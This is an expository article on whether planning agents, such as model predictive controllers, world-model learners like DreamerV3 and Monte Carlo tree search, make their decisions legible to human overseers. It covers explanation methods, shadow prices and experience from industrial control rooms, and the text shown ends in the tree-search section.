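# Does explicit lookahead planning make an agent's decisions legible to human overseers?

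## What is the claim that planning agents are easier to understand?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a program that repeatedly takes in an observation and selects an action. Examples include robot controllers, chess programs and flight-booking software. Some agents use a *reactive policy*, which maps the current observation straight to an action, usually with a neural network. Others are *planners*. Each time a planner acts, it uses a model of its surroundings to predict where several candidate actions would lead and picks an action by comparing the predicted results.

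Researchers in robotics, reinforcement learning and human-computer interaction have argued that planners are easier for people to understand. They reason that a planner has to compute its predictions before it can act, so the predictions are in the computer's memory, where a person can look at them. If seeing the predictions helps people understand the planner, it should most help an *overseer*, someone who must approve, correct or stop an agent's actions in limited time. Whether it helps depends on the kind of planner and on what "understand" means.

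### One choice, made two ways

In a made-up example, a warehouse robot carrying a box is at a junction and has to get to the loading bay. It can turn left into aisle A, turn right into aisle B, or wait. It loses one point for every step.

A reactive policy receives the camera image and outputs three scores: left 0.71, right 0.24, wait 0.05. The robot turns left. Someone with access to the scores can see how the options ranked and by how much. They can also test what affects the scores, for instance by painting an object out of the image and running the network again. But the output doesn't describe what is down either aisle or what would happen to the robot there.

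A planner that looks two steps ahead produces a good deal more:

| First action | Predicted state | Best next action | Predicted state after that | Predicted rewards | Estimated value from there on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Aisle A, clear | Forward | End of aisle A | −1, −1 | −2 | −4 |
| Wait | Junction | Left | Aisle A, clear | −1, −1 | −3 | −5 |
| Right | Aisle B, pallet in the way | Back out | Junction | −1, −1 | −4 | −6 |

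The robot turns left again, and now a person can find out why it did not turn right. The model predicted a pallet in aisle B, and backing out would waste two steps. Suppose the overseer can see on another camera that a worker is kneeling in aisle A. If the screen shows the table, the overseer can easily spot the mistake before the robot moves, because the top row lists aisle A as clear. The overseer cannot tell whether the worker affected the score if the screen shows only 0.71.

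However, the −2 in the top row comes from a trained network that estimates the remaining cost, with no further prediction behind it. An engineer who wants to know why it is −2 rather than −6 is no better off than with the 0.71, since the planner still relies on an opaque number two steps further on. The table also makes planners look easier to understand than many are by describing states in English, where many learned models would give a long list of numbers.

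### The basic terms

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in that state. A *reward* is a number that scores what happens at each step (here, always −1). A *policy* is any rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *value function* estimates how much reward will follow from a state. The *world model* predicts what follows from a state and an action, and the *horizon* is how many steps ahead the planner predicts (two in the warehouse). A *rollout* is one simulated sequence of actions and predicted states. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) reserves "trajectory" for sequences that really happened, which is useful when comparing them with rollouts.

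With these terms the planner's rule fits on one line. For a horizon of $H$ steps, it looks for the actions that maximise

$$\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^{k}\,\hat r_k \;+\; \gamma^{H}\,V(\hat s_H)$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, $\hat s_H$ is the predicted state at the horizon, $V$ is the value function, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The warehouse table sets $\gamma$ to 1, so the top row comes to −1 − 1 − 2 = −4.

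A value function alone does not count as a world model, because it sums up how useful a state is and leaves out how the world changes, according to *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) similarly separates the world model from the rest of the planner. It calls the model descriptive because it predicts what an action would do, and the planner normative because it applies an objective to choose among actions. Blurring the two makes it hard to see where a failure began, according to the paper.

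That warning contains one of the better arguments for planners. Suppose the robot drives into aisle A and hits the worker. The model may have predicted an empty aisle, or it may have predicted the worker correctly but the designers had attached no penalty to hitting people. These faults need different repairs. A saved copy of the table would show which one occurred, while the score of 0.71 is compatible with both.

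### Planning in the moment and planning in training

An agent can have a world model and still act reactively. Alver and Precup (2022), in *Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of planning with a model. In decision-time planning, the agent starts from its current state and computes a single action for that state. In background planning, the agent uses simulated experience to keep improving stored value estimates for many states, and looks up those estimates when it needs to act.

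Dreamer, a well-known family of learning agents, uses background planning. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) presented its third version, DreamerV3, in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. DreamerV3 has three networks: a world model, a critic that estimates value, and an actor that outputs actions. During training, the world model and the actor generate imagined sequences of up to 16 steps. The critic learns to estimate the returns, and the actor learns to favour actions that lead to high ones. When the trained agent plays, it samples its action from the actor "without lookahead planning". Part of the world model still turns incoming images into the internal state that the actor reads, but the agent does not simulate alternatives.

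DreamerV3's world model can produce predictions that people can easily watch as video. Given five images and a list of actions, it generated 45 further frames of a maze and of a four-legged robot. The video shows what the world model has learned, but the agent doesn't use it to pick its next move. An overseer could easily mistake it for the agent's reasons.

The same kind of model can serve either purpose. Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, planned at each step, as Murphy (2024) notes in *Reinforcement Learning*. It used *model predictive control* (MPC), which optimises a sequence of actions over the horizon, carries out the first one and then plans again. *Dream-MPC* (2026) puts planning back into Dreamer, so the imagined futures help determine what the agent does. Its planner adds noise to the actor's suggestion to get several candidate sequences, and predicts states, rewards and values for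 each. It then adjusts the actions in the direction that raises the predicted return, and the agent carries out the first action of the best sequence.

The question to ask about a system is therefore what it computes when it acts. Developers have a practical reason to reduce that computation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that MPC does its computation at decision time and can be computationally demanding to run, while a Dreamer-style agent does it during training and then needs little computation to act. A company that cuts its running costs this way also removes the predictions that an overseer would have looked at. Even true planners keep no record unless someone decides to save one. Alver and Precup observe that they usually discard the value estimates they compute for the current state once they have chosen an action.

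*Implicit planning* is a harder case, in which a network does planning-like computation without a separate model or search procedure. The network may compute something like a prediction, but there is no obvious place to read it.

### Who makes the claim

The most prominent advocate of planning is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who teaches at New York University and is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds AI around world models. *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), his slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, describes two ways to build an agent, with labels that echo psychologists' distinction between fast and deliberate thinking. "System 1" maps a state to an action, with "no way to imagine the effect of actions". "System 2" uses a world model to predict consequences and searches for actions that accomplish the task, while "guardrail objectives" (extra cost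 terms in the search) implement safety constraints. LeCun puts agents built on large language models in the first group, which is debatable now that many of them write out a plan before they act.

Yann LeCun also made the argument in a lecture at Brown University, where he said that producing an action without being able to predict its consequences is a very bad method and "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026).

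In slides from a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". On its website, AMI Labs promises systems that "are controllable and safe" and that plan "subject to safety guardrails". In these passages, neither claims that people will be able to read the plans. Controllability and legibility are different properties, and a system can have either one without the other. Passengers control a lift by pressing the button for their floor, but hardly any of them could say how it decides which call to answer first. If a chess computer prints its whole analysis, its opponent can see that analysis but has no control over the computer.

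LeCun's design does not need a human to read the predicted states. The program evaluates the guardrail terms on those states, which can be in any format the terms accept. LeCun prefers abstract representations to pictures. AMI Labs has not promised legibility, so it would be unfair to fault the lab for failing to deliver it and wrong to cite the lab's promises as support for the legibility claim.

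Moerland and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of agents that learn with a world model, suggest that such a model may help with explanation because the agent can communicate both its goals and how it intends to reach them. Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, are more definite. They write that an agent without a model computes a value for each action and takes the highest, while an agent with a model builds a tree of predicted states as it selects its action. They argue that agents with a model "offer a richer space for explanation" because people can interpret the actions and states in the tree. Dodge and colleagues tried this out with human assessors, using a strategy game whose states people can understand. Their argument applies to other planners only to the extent that people can understand those planners' states.

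Wang and colleagues argue that a robot's plan is easier to inspect when it is exposed, because people can often visualise it, score it or replace it. When a robot's prediction stays inside the network that produces its actions, they say, it is hard to tell whether the robot acts on a learned understanding of physics or whether practice at predicting merely improved its vision. But they also count compact plans made of learned numbers as exposed, and concede that these are efficient partly because they hide details. Their definition of an explicit planner is also broader than the one used here. It includes a robot that generates one video of the future and then works out movements to match it, even if the robot never compared that future with another.

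### Four things "legible" can mean

In these arguments, "easier to understand" has several meanings, so it helps to name each one separately. The information an agent exposes is *readable* if people can follow it and *faithful* if it reflects what caused the decision. It is *predictive* if it shows what the agent will do, and *checkable* if people can compare it with something independent of the agent, like the second camera in the warehouse.

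Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects the system's actual reasoning. Their example is a system with an added component that learns to write explanations from ones people wrote. Its explanations will sound right, but they aren't guaranteed to match how the system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge reading such an explanation beside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, and suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The DreamerV3 film carries the same risk if someone presents it as the reason for a move. The opposite failure is probably more common. A complete log of everything a planner computed is perfectly faithful, but it runs to millions of numbers that nobody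 can follow.

The usual name for the predictive test is simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as how well people can predict a system's outputs given its explanations, and notes that this shifts the question from internal causes to usefulness. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested it in two forms. In forward simulation, people see an input with an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the output for a changed input. For the warehouse robot, a counterfactual question might be "where will it go if somebody moves the pallet?"

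People can predict an agent's actions without seeing what causes them. A night-shift worker who has watched the reactive robot for a month may predict its turns almost perfectly without having seen any of its scores. Seeing the causes also doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. The planner's table shows the robot going left and then forward, but an MPC-type planner carries out only the first action before it plans again. If a forklift appears after that step, the new plan may have the robot wait. An overseer reading the old table would then have correctly understood why the robot turned left, but wrongly expected it to go forward next.

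Fok and Weld (2023), who study people making decisions with advice from an AI, argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that for a single isolated decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it helps the person check the advice. An unfaithful explanation can help with this, although they admit that is hard to arrange, and a faithful one can take too much effort to check. In the warehouse, an overseer can check "aisle A, clear" with one glance at a camera, but checking the −2 would take many trial runs. Fok and Weld allow that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what a system can do. An overseer who works with the same agent every day therefore has reason to care about both faithfulness and ease of checking.

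A plan is checkable only if the overseer can test it independently, and that independence is easy to lose. If the overseer tests a plan by running it through the same world model that produced it, the test will repeat any error in that model instead of catching it.

People need different things from this list. An accident investigator has time and wants the real cause. Someone ready to press the stop button mainly needs to know what the robot is about to do, and a crude forecast would be enough as long as it was reliable.

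### Legible motion

Roboticists also use "legible" in a narrower sense, to describe how a robot moves. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) and *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) formally define motion as legible if it lets an observer infer the correct goal quickly and confidently. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

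The two can conflict. Picture a robot hand reaching for a green object with a red one close by. The direct path is the predictable one, but for much of the way it would suit either object. If the hand swings out, away from the red object, the goal is clear early on, at the price of a path that nobody would have expected. Dragan and Srinivasa model the observer with Bayes' rule. After seeing part of a path $\xi$, the observer's probability for a goal $G$ is

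$$P(G \mid \xi) \propto P(\xi \mid G)\,P(G)$$

and the observer treats a complete path as exponentially less likely the more it costs, where cost might simply be length. Swinging wide would be a wasteful way to reach the red object, so the probability of green rises sooner. The robot plans its movement to make the correct inference as likely as possible. There is a limit to this: in user studies with novices, too much exaggeration confused people and lowered their confidence about what the robot was doing, so the method keeps the path within a set distance of what people expect.

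Legibility in this sense doesn't require access to the robot's computations, because observers infer its goal from its movement alone. A reactive policy could be legible if its training rewarded movement that reveals the goal. A planner that displays every predicted state on a screen may still reach for the green object in a way that leaves the person across the table unsure which object it is reaching for.

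## Can operators tell why a model predictive controller acted?

Model predictive control (MPC) should be the easiest kind of planner to understand. Engineers usually write its world model themselves or fit a simple one to measurements from the plant, so its states are quantities with names and units, such as the temperature in a greenhouse or the pressure in a reactor, and its limits are named too. MPC can also run on a learned model whose states mean nothing to people, which makes it much harder to understand. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, 2015), a review by engineers from Honeywell, Saudi Aramco and the University of British Columbia, dates an early form of MPC to around 1980. Refineries and chemical plants have relied on MPC for decades, so control-room operators have long experience supervising an explicit planner, which they can also switch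 off in most plants.

### What the controller computes

At each step, the controller measures the current state $x_{\text{meas}}$ and receives a forecast $\hat d_k$ of outside influences such as the weather. It then searches for the sequence of inputs $u_0, \dots, u_{H-1}$ that solves

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{H-1}} \; \Big[\, \ell_T(x_H) + \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \ell(x_k,u_k) \Big]$$

subject to

$$x_0 = x_{\text{meas}}, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,u_k,\hat d_k), \qquad g(x_k,u_k,\hat d_k) \le 0, \qquad g_T(x_H) \le 0.$$

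Here $\ell$ is the cost of one step, and $\ell_T$ is the cost of the state at the horizon, which serves the same purpose as the value function in the warehouse. The function $f$ is the world model. The functions $g$ and $g_T$ are the constraints, and a positive value means a violation. As always in MPC, the controller applies only $u_0$ before it measures and plans again.

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) applies this formulation to a simulated greenhouse, among other systems. The greenhouse's state consists of air temperature, carbon dioxide, humidity and crop mass. The controller sets the vents, carbon dioxide supply, heating and cooling every 15 minutes. Its cost function adds energy and carbon dioxide bills and penalties for uncomfortable conditions, and subtracts the predicted market value of the crop.

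They also give a simpler example of why such a controller can puzzle people. A greenhouse is at 22°C and its upper limit is 25°C. The sun is about to come out, and the model predicts 28°C in three steps if the cooling stays off, so the controller starts cooling now. An operator who looks at the thermometer sees the cooler running three degrees below the limit, which looks like a fault or a waste of electricity. A thermostat would have waited until the greenhouse was too hot, so the reason for cooling would have been obvious.

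In this case, a plot of the predicted temperature without cooling would show the operator why the controller acted, because the curve would cross a line marking the 25°C limit. But a real controller may have dozens of limits, and its plan may come close to several of them at once. The operator then needs to know which limit caused the action.

### Shadow prices

Many optimisation programs return the best plan and, as a by-product, one number for each constraint. This number, called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) multiplier in mathematics and a *shadow price* in economics, measures how much the total cost would fall, per unit, if someone relaxed that constraint slightly.

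A toy version of the greenhouse shows where the number comes from. Let $u$ be the degrees of cooling, and let the electricity cost $u^2$. The temperature will be $28-u$, which must not exceed 25, and the cooler can manage at most 10 degrees. The cheapest permitted choice is plainly $u=3$, at a cost of 9. To get the shadow prices, add each constraint to the cost with a multiplier in front:

$$L = u^2 + \lambda_1(28-u-25) + \lambda_2(u-10)$$

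At the best plan, a tiny change in $u$ must leave $L$ unchanged, so the derivative of $L$ with respect to $u$ is zero: $2u - \lambda_1 + \lambda_2 = 0$. Complementary slackness requires the multiplier to be zero for any constraint that is not at its limit. The cooler has seven degrees of capacity left, so $\lambda_2 = 0$, and substituting $u = 3$ gives $\lambda_1 = 6$. As a check, raising the temperature limit from 25°C to 25.1°C would reduce the required cooling from 3 degrees to 2.9, and $u^2$ from 9 to 8.41. That reduction of 0.59 is close to the 0.6 we get by multiplying $\lambda_1$ by the 0.1-degree change.

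A positive multiplier therefore means that the constraint is *binding*. The plan reaches the limit, and loosening the limit would allow a plan that scores better on the controller's objective. In the toy example, the temperature limit has a positive multiplier and the cooler's capacity limit has a multiplier of zero, so the temperature limit explains the cooling.

This works best when the problem is convex, which means roughly that any plan better than all its neighbours is also the best plan overall. Naagarajan and colleagues give conditions under which the positive multipliers identify all the binding constraints and no others. The model must be linear, the constraints convex and the cost function strictly convex, so that only one plan is best. The binding constraints must not duplicate each other. If an engineer had entered the 25°C limit twice by mistake, the program could divide the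 multiplier of 6 between the two copies in any proportion. Finally, no constraint may be binding by coincidence. If the model predicted exactly 25°C with the cooler off, the plan would touch the limit, but loosening the limit would not lower the cost function, so its multiplier would be zero. Naagarajan and colleagues put such coincidences at 3–5% of convex cases and duplication at 1–2%.

Greenhouses and chemical reactors are not linear, so the guarantee is weaker for them. The program may find a plan that is better than every similar plan but worse than a quite different one. Its multipliers still show which limits constrain that plan, but they don't explain why the controller isn't following the better one. An operator who asks "why not just open the vents?" may be asking about that better plan, and the answer could be that the search never reached it.

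Multipliers can also be hard to interpret in practice. Numerical solvers return tiny non-zero values for constraints that do not affect the solution, so someone must choose a cut-off. Naagarajan and colleagues used cut-offs between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-6}$ and classified 96–98% of constraints correctly. Multipliers for different constraints are difficult to compare because their units differ: one may be per degree and another per bar of pressure. And a limit has a multiplier only if it is written as a constraint. The simulated greenhouse has hard limits of 14°C and 30°C, but the narrower comfort band of 18–26°C is a penalty in the objective, so it has no multiplier even though most of the controller's effort goes into staying within it.

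### Solving the problem again

A more direct method is to change the problem and see whether the decision changes. Naagarajan and colleagues do this in two ways. They remove the action and use the model to predict whether the plant would break a limit. They also remove the suspected limit, or its penalty, and solve the whole problem again. If the new first action differs and the new plan breaks the old limit, they count that limit as a cause of the original action. In the toy example, removing the 25°C limit makes zero cooling optimal, and the temperature rises to 28°C.

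In one case, at 07:45 on a cold morning, the greenhouse is at 21.9°C and the controller runs the heating at 70% of full power. The model predicts that the temperature at 10:30 will be 20.2°C with the heating on and 17.5°C, below the comfort band, without it. The heating therefore matters even though the greenhouse is comfortably warm at 07:45. The check took about a fifth of a second on average, which is negligible for a controller that acts every 15 minutes.

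This test gives good evidence of faithfulness because it reruns the optimisation that produced the decision, but it can miss causes. Suppose the temperature and humidity limits would each have forced the vents open by the same amount. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so the test would identify neither as a cause. Both runs also use the same world model, so if that model overestimates the sun's heat, the test will indicate that the cooling was necessary even when it wasn't.

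Operators often want to know why the controller didn't do what they expected. *Counterfactual Explanations for Power System Optimisation* (2025) describes how to calculate the smallest change to the problem's input data that would move the solution into the range the user expected. For the greenhouse, the answer might be that the cooler would have stayed off if the forecast had contained 20% less sunshine. An operator can then check the forecast against the actual weather.

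### How good are automatic explanations?

*Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (HCA), Naagarajan and colleagues' method, turns this kind of evidence into written explanations. It combines shadow prices and re-solving with a hand-made map of physical relationships (sunshine raises temperature, ventilation lowers it) and a statistical search through past data for delayed causes. The program then tries five kinds of reason in a fixed order, from safety limits to historical patterns, and selects the first that the evidence supports. GPT-4o, a language model, writes the explanation from that reason.

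The paper compares HCA with several other methods, including LIME and SHAP, two popular tools that explain an output by estimating how much each current input contributed to it. When a greenhouse turned on its heating at 05:30, LIME's explanation was that the temperatures inside and outside were low. HCA's was that, without heating, the forecast cold would bring the greenhouse down to 17.5°C by 10:30. HCA's explanation is clearly more useful, but it calls 18°C the "minimum safety constraint", while the paper's description of the greenhouse puts the safety limit at 14°C and makes 18°C the edge of the comfort band. An operator short of fuel might well treat those two limits differently.

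The tests covered the greenhouse, a building's heating and cooling, and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem based on a chemical plant. The table gives the scores for HCA, LIME and MPC-XAI. The team built MPC-XAI as a comparison method, using the sensitivity of the controller's outputs to its inputs.

| System | Method | Answer correctness | F | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse | HCA | 0.478 | 0.312 | 0.217 |
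| | LIME | 0.311 | 0.086 | 0.202 |
| | MPC-XAI | 0.357 | 1.000 | 0.106 |
| Building | HCA | 0.394 | 0.000 | 0.096 |
| | LIME | 0.225 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| | MPC-XAI | 0.194 | 1.000 | 0.055 |
| Chemical plant | HCA | 0.406 | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| | LIME | 0.356 | 0.035 | 0.054 |
| | MPC-XAI | 0.378 | 0.997 | 0.087 |

Answer correctness measures how closely an explanation matches a human-written reference in meaning and facts. HCA scored highest of these three methods on all three systems, although 0.478 is not a high score. The paper reports that two to three days of calibration raises it to about 0.88. That figure comes from the building (0.894) and the chemical plant (0.880), where engineers can tune the cut-offs for the shadow prices. The greenhouse's comfort band has no shadow prices and therefore no cut-offs to tune, so nobody has shown that calibration raises the 0.478 to 0.88.

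F stands for faithfulness, used here more narrowly than before to mean the share of an explanation's statements that the current state or the multipliers support. R stands for relevance. The paper gives no formula for R, only a statement that F and R measure how well explanations align with the context and the controller's behaviour. HCA scores low on both, and its F score for the building is zero.

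Naagarajan and colleagues reply that F is low because the explanations rely on forecasts. They have a point. "It is 22°C" would count as supported and "it will be 28°C" would not, though only the forecast explains the cooling. A method can get a perfect F by only repeating sensor readings. But multipliers also count as support, and the building's controller has them, so a score of zero for the building is strange. Because F is so hard to interpret, the case for HCA rests mainly on its resemblance to what human annotators wrote, which is closer to a test of plausibility than of cause.

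More worryingly, the paper finds that HCA sometimes attributes an action to present conditions when the controller was responding to a forecast, which is the mistake HCA was designed to avoid. Naagarajan and colleagues report that this misattribution reaches 45% for the greenhouse, 30% for the chemical plant and 15% for the building. They trace it to the statistical search, which has too few examples of rare events, such as cold snaps, to link them to the controller's early response.

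The language model is meant only to put the evidence into words, but it may also affect which cause is listed first. In 67 greenhouse cases, the precision of the top-listed cause, judged against expert annotations, was 0.71 with a fixed template and 0.90 with GPT-4o, although a broader ranking score barely changed.

Seven people (four control engineers, two psychologists and one mathematician) also rated the explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.43 for clarity, 3.29 for accuracy, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness. Agreement between the raters was low, at 0.26 for clarity and 0.12 for accuracy, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. When they compared methods directly, they preferred HCA to LIME or SHAP in 62–71% of choices, depending on the question. None of them used the explanations while running a plant, and the paper leaves studies with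 operators to future work.

### Large and nonlinear controllers

In refineries, a controller's actions are often hard to understand because the optimisation problem is so large. Industrial MPC usually works in two stages. A linear program finds the most profitable steady operating point, then a second optimisation works out how to move the plant there. The controller sets the *manipulated variables* (such as a steam flow) and has to keep the *controlled variables* (such as a product's purity) within limits. A linear program is as transparent as planning gets, since every coefficient can be read, but Siang and O'Connor (2025), in *Explainable LP-MPC*, describe staff searching through large tables of numbers to find out why the controller is cutting the feed rate.

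The program reports a shadow price for each limit that it has reached, but the price alone doesn't tell staff which valve is holding the plant at that limit. Siang and O'Connor found a way to split it up. When the program has a unique, well-behaved solution, the number of controlled variables at their limits equals the number of manipulated variables that are still free to move. The effects of the free inputs on the limited outputs then form a square matrix $G_A$, and the shadow prices are

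$$\lambda^{\mathsf T} = c_u^{\mathsf T} G_A^{-1}, \qquad \text{so that} \qquad \lambda_j = \sum_i c_i\,[G_A^{-1}]_{ij},$$

where $c_i$ is the cost of moving input $i$. Each term in the sum is one input's contribution to the price of limit $j$.

In their small example, two inputs have costs of 12.5 and 0.1. The first output's price is about −56.2, the sum of −81.4 from the first input and 25.1 from the second. The negative total means that the output is at its upper limit. The first input clearly matters most for this output. It also contributes slightly more than the second input to the second output's price (1.02 against 0.94). To avoid assigning one input to both outputs, the method chooses the one-to-one pairing with the best total score, which matches the first input with the first output and the second input with the second output.

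They applied this minute by minute to a 200-day record of an industrial controller with 30 manipulated and 63 controlled variables. Most of the behaviour was repetitive. For each input, the three most frequent situations covered more than 99% of the time. One input held the same output at its upper limit for 99.4% of the period. An engineer can therefore ignore most of the table and look into the unusual cases, such as an input stuck at its own lower limit for 55.5% of the time.

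Siang and O'Connor tried the method on controllers with up to 65 manipulated and 65 controlled variables. They chose the scaling that most consistently gave pairs that "made engineering sense", and they acknowledge that the pairs can't be checked against an accepted ground truth. They also show that a change in costs can alter the pairs without changing the operating point the program chooses. The pairs therefore give engineers a readable summary of a decision, but not necessarily the only correct explanation of it.

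Nonlinearity also makes MPC harder to explain. *ExAMPC* (Allamaa, Patrinos and Son, 2025) credits linear MPC with "inherent explainability", but says that the clarity diminishes when the plant is more complicated than the model or behaves chaotically. With a linear model, engineers can sometimes solve the problem in advance for every possible state and store the answers in a table, which gives them a reactive policy that takes the same actions as the planner. These tables take up a lot of memory, and the method doesn't suit nonlinear MPC. The paper also points out that the prediction stops at the horizon. This makes it hard to work out how the plant will behave over a long series of plans, even for an engineer who understands each one.

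For nonlinear controllers, researchers train a second model to imitate the controller's plans and then explain that model. In a simulated racing car, the controller planned seven seconds ahead. The researchers compressed each planned curve from 350 points to 15 numbers that describe features such as its average level and rate of change, then used SHAP to relate those numbers to the car's current measurements. The results were sensible. For example, the largest steering angles went with low speeds, as they should in a car that reaches 330 km/h.

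They tested the explanation in a simulated parking task where the right answer was known. When they raised the controller's penalty on speed errors from 3.1 to 20, the influence of speed errors in the explanation grew, as expected. This is reassuring, but the explanation still describes a copy of the controller, and one version of that copy broke the limits in 8,113 of 57,632 parking test cases. Adding a penalty for violations during training reduced that to 556. SHAP also has the weakness that Naagarajan and colleagues criticise, because it relates the plan to present measurements and doesn't identify the future limit that shaped it.

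### In the control room

A correct MPC decision can look wrong to operators. Forbes and colleagues describe a paper mill dryer in which the steam pressures in two sections affect the paper's moisture at two points. A disturbance pushes both moisture readings off target. If each pressure has its own simple feedback loop, the first reading returns to its target, but the second stays off because its steam pressure has reached the maximum. MPC instead lets the first reading fall below target, since this brings the second closer to its own. Many operators used to single loops will think the controller has overreacted.

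In process control, people find a reactive single-loop controller easier to follow than a planner. Advocates of planners usually compare them with neural networks, whose workings are obscure, rather than with a hand-built rule that has one input and one output. Displaying its predictions is unlikely to make a planner with 100 variables as simple as that rule. Plants use the planner because it runs them better, which it does by making hard-to-see trade-offs between variables.

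Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may turn MPC off each time they don't understand it, possibly for the rest of the shift, or go to the other extreme and leave everything to the controller. They advise showing operators the predicted values, highlighting the limits in force, and talking through examples like the dryer. Engineers also have to win over operators in buildings. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) reports on a trial of MPC on two floors of an office building at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. David Blum, a research scientist there, stressed that coordinating with the building's operators takes time but is necessary to establish trust.

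It is hard to say how often operators switch a controller off because it confuses them. Boder's *Switching off*, which draws on 39 years of experience with industrial control, lists poor understanding as one cause among many, along with a missing limit, a model that no longer fits the plant, and operators who like running the unit themselves. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites average uptimes of 86% in a Shell survey of advanced controllers and 77% in a study of ethylene plants. Those figures are old and don't separate the reasons a controller was off.

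Operators are sometimes right to intervene. Siang and O'Connor give three main reasons why staff switch a controller off or tighten its limits to make it act as they want. One is that they don't understand its objective or find its solution counter-intuitive. The other two are real faults: wrong costs and inconsistencies in the model. A good explanation helps an overseer tell a clever trade-off from a mistake. An explanation that made every action sound reasonable would lead operators to leave more controllers running, even when they were faulty.

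Tightening a limit, which engineers call clamping, can also make the controller's later decisions harder to explain. Boder once investigated a refinery where the optimiser had been off for quite a while. The operators had gradually clamped most of the limits, until the controller had no freedom left to optimise. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens. Staff clamp a variable because of a broken instrument, the repair takes days or weeks, and nobody remembers to restore the limit. The controller then has one fewer way to keep the plant where it should be and may, for example, change the feed rate instead. That plan is correct given the limits, but it results from a setting somebody changed weeks earlier.

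That setting is displayed on a screen, but the controller for one unit at the Burnaby refinery in Canada has over 100 variables, and an investigation may involve more than 400 separate graphs. In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) studied operators' work and found that tables of numbers spread over several pages did not help them much to monitor or diagnose MPC. They designed a better display. Two decades later, Elnawawi and colleagues learned from people in the industry that plants had not adopted it as widely as expected, and they found many of the same problems in current commercial software.

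Ranjan and Kaisare (2020) note in *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC) and Human Operators* that few studies have tried to quantify operators' difficulties with MPC. They built a simulated plant with two reactors and a separator, where researchers can introduce faults, record every click and keystroke, and add eye trackers to see what the operator looks at before overriding the controller.

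## Does a search tree give the reason for a move?

The controllers in a refinery set valves and heaters to any position within a range. Other planners pick from a list of separate moves, as in chess, and many of them use *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS), which grows a tree of possible futures by repeated simulation and spends most of its effort on promising branches. The root is the current situation, each branch is an action, and each node is the situation that the action leads to. Engineers can save the tree, which records the moves the program tried, how often it tried them and how well they turned out. The most common versions of MCTS do not always play the move that turned out best in simulation, though an overseer who reads the tree will naturally assume that they do.

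### One simulation

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level in each within 24 hours. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents its successor, MuZero, which uses nearly the same search but with a learned model in place of the rules of the game.

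Both programs have a neural network that takes in a position and outputs its estimated value and a *policy prior*. The prior is a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess at which moves are good. One simulation then has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest selection score. It does the same at the next position, and so on, until it reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet.
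2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the value of the new position and supplies a prior for each move from there. Many older versions of MCTS play random moves to the end of the game instead and record who won.
4. Backup: the program goes back along the path to the root. For every move on the path, it adds one to the visit count and updates the average value. In a two-player game it also switches the sign at each turn, because a good result for one player is a bad one for the other.

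The selection score of move $a$ in position $s$ is

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the average value of the simulations that went through the move, $P$ is its prior and $N$ is its visit count. The sum adds up the visits to all the moves from that position, and the constant $c$ sets how much the second term matters. That term is large for moves that the network likes and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as the visits accumulate. MuZero sets $c$ to 1.25 and adds a correction that grows so slowly that it is still only about 0.02 after 400 simulations.

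When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits from the root, as Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) explain in *Finding the Time to Think*. The selection score and the average value affect this choice only through their earlier effect on the visits. Visit counts are more reliable than averages here because a move tried only twice may have a perfect average by luck, whereas a move collects hundreds of visits only if its score stays high.

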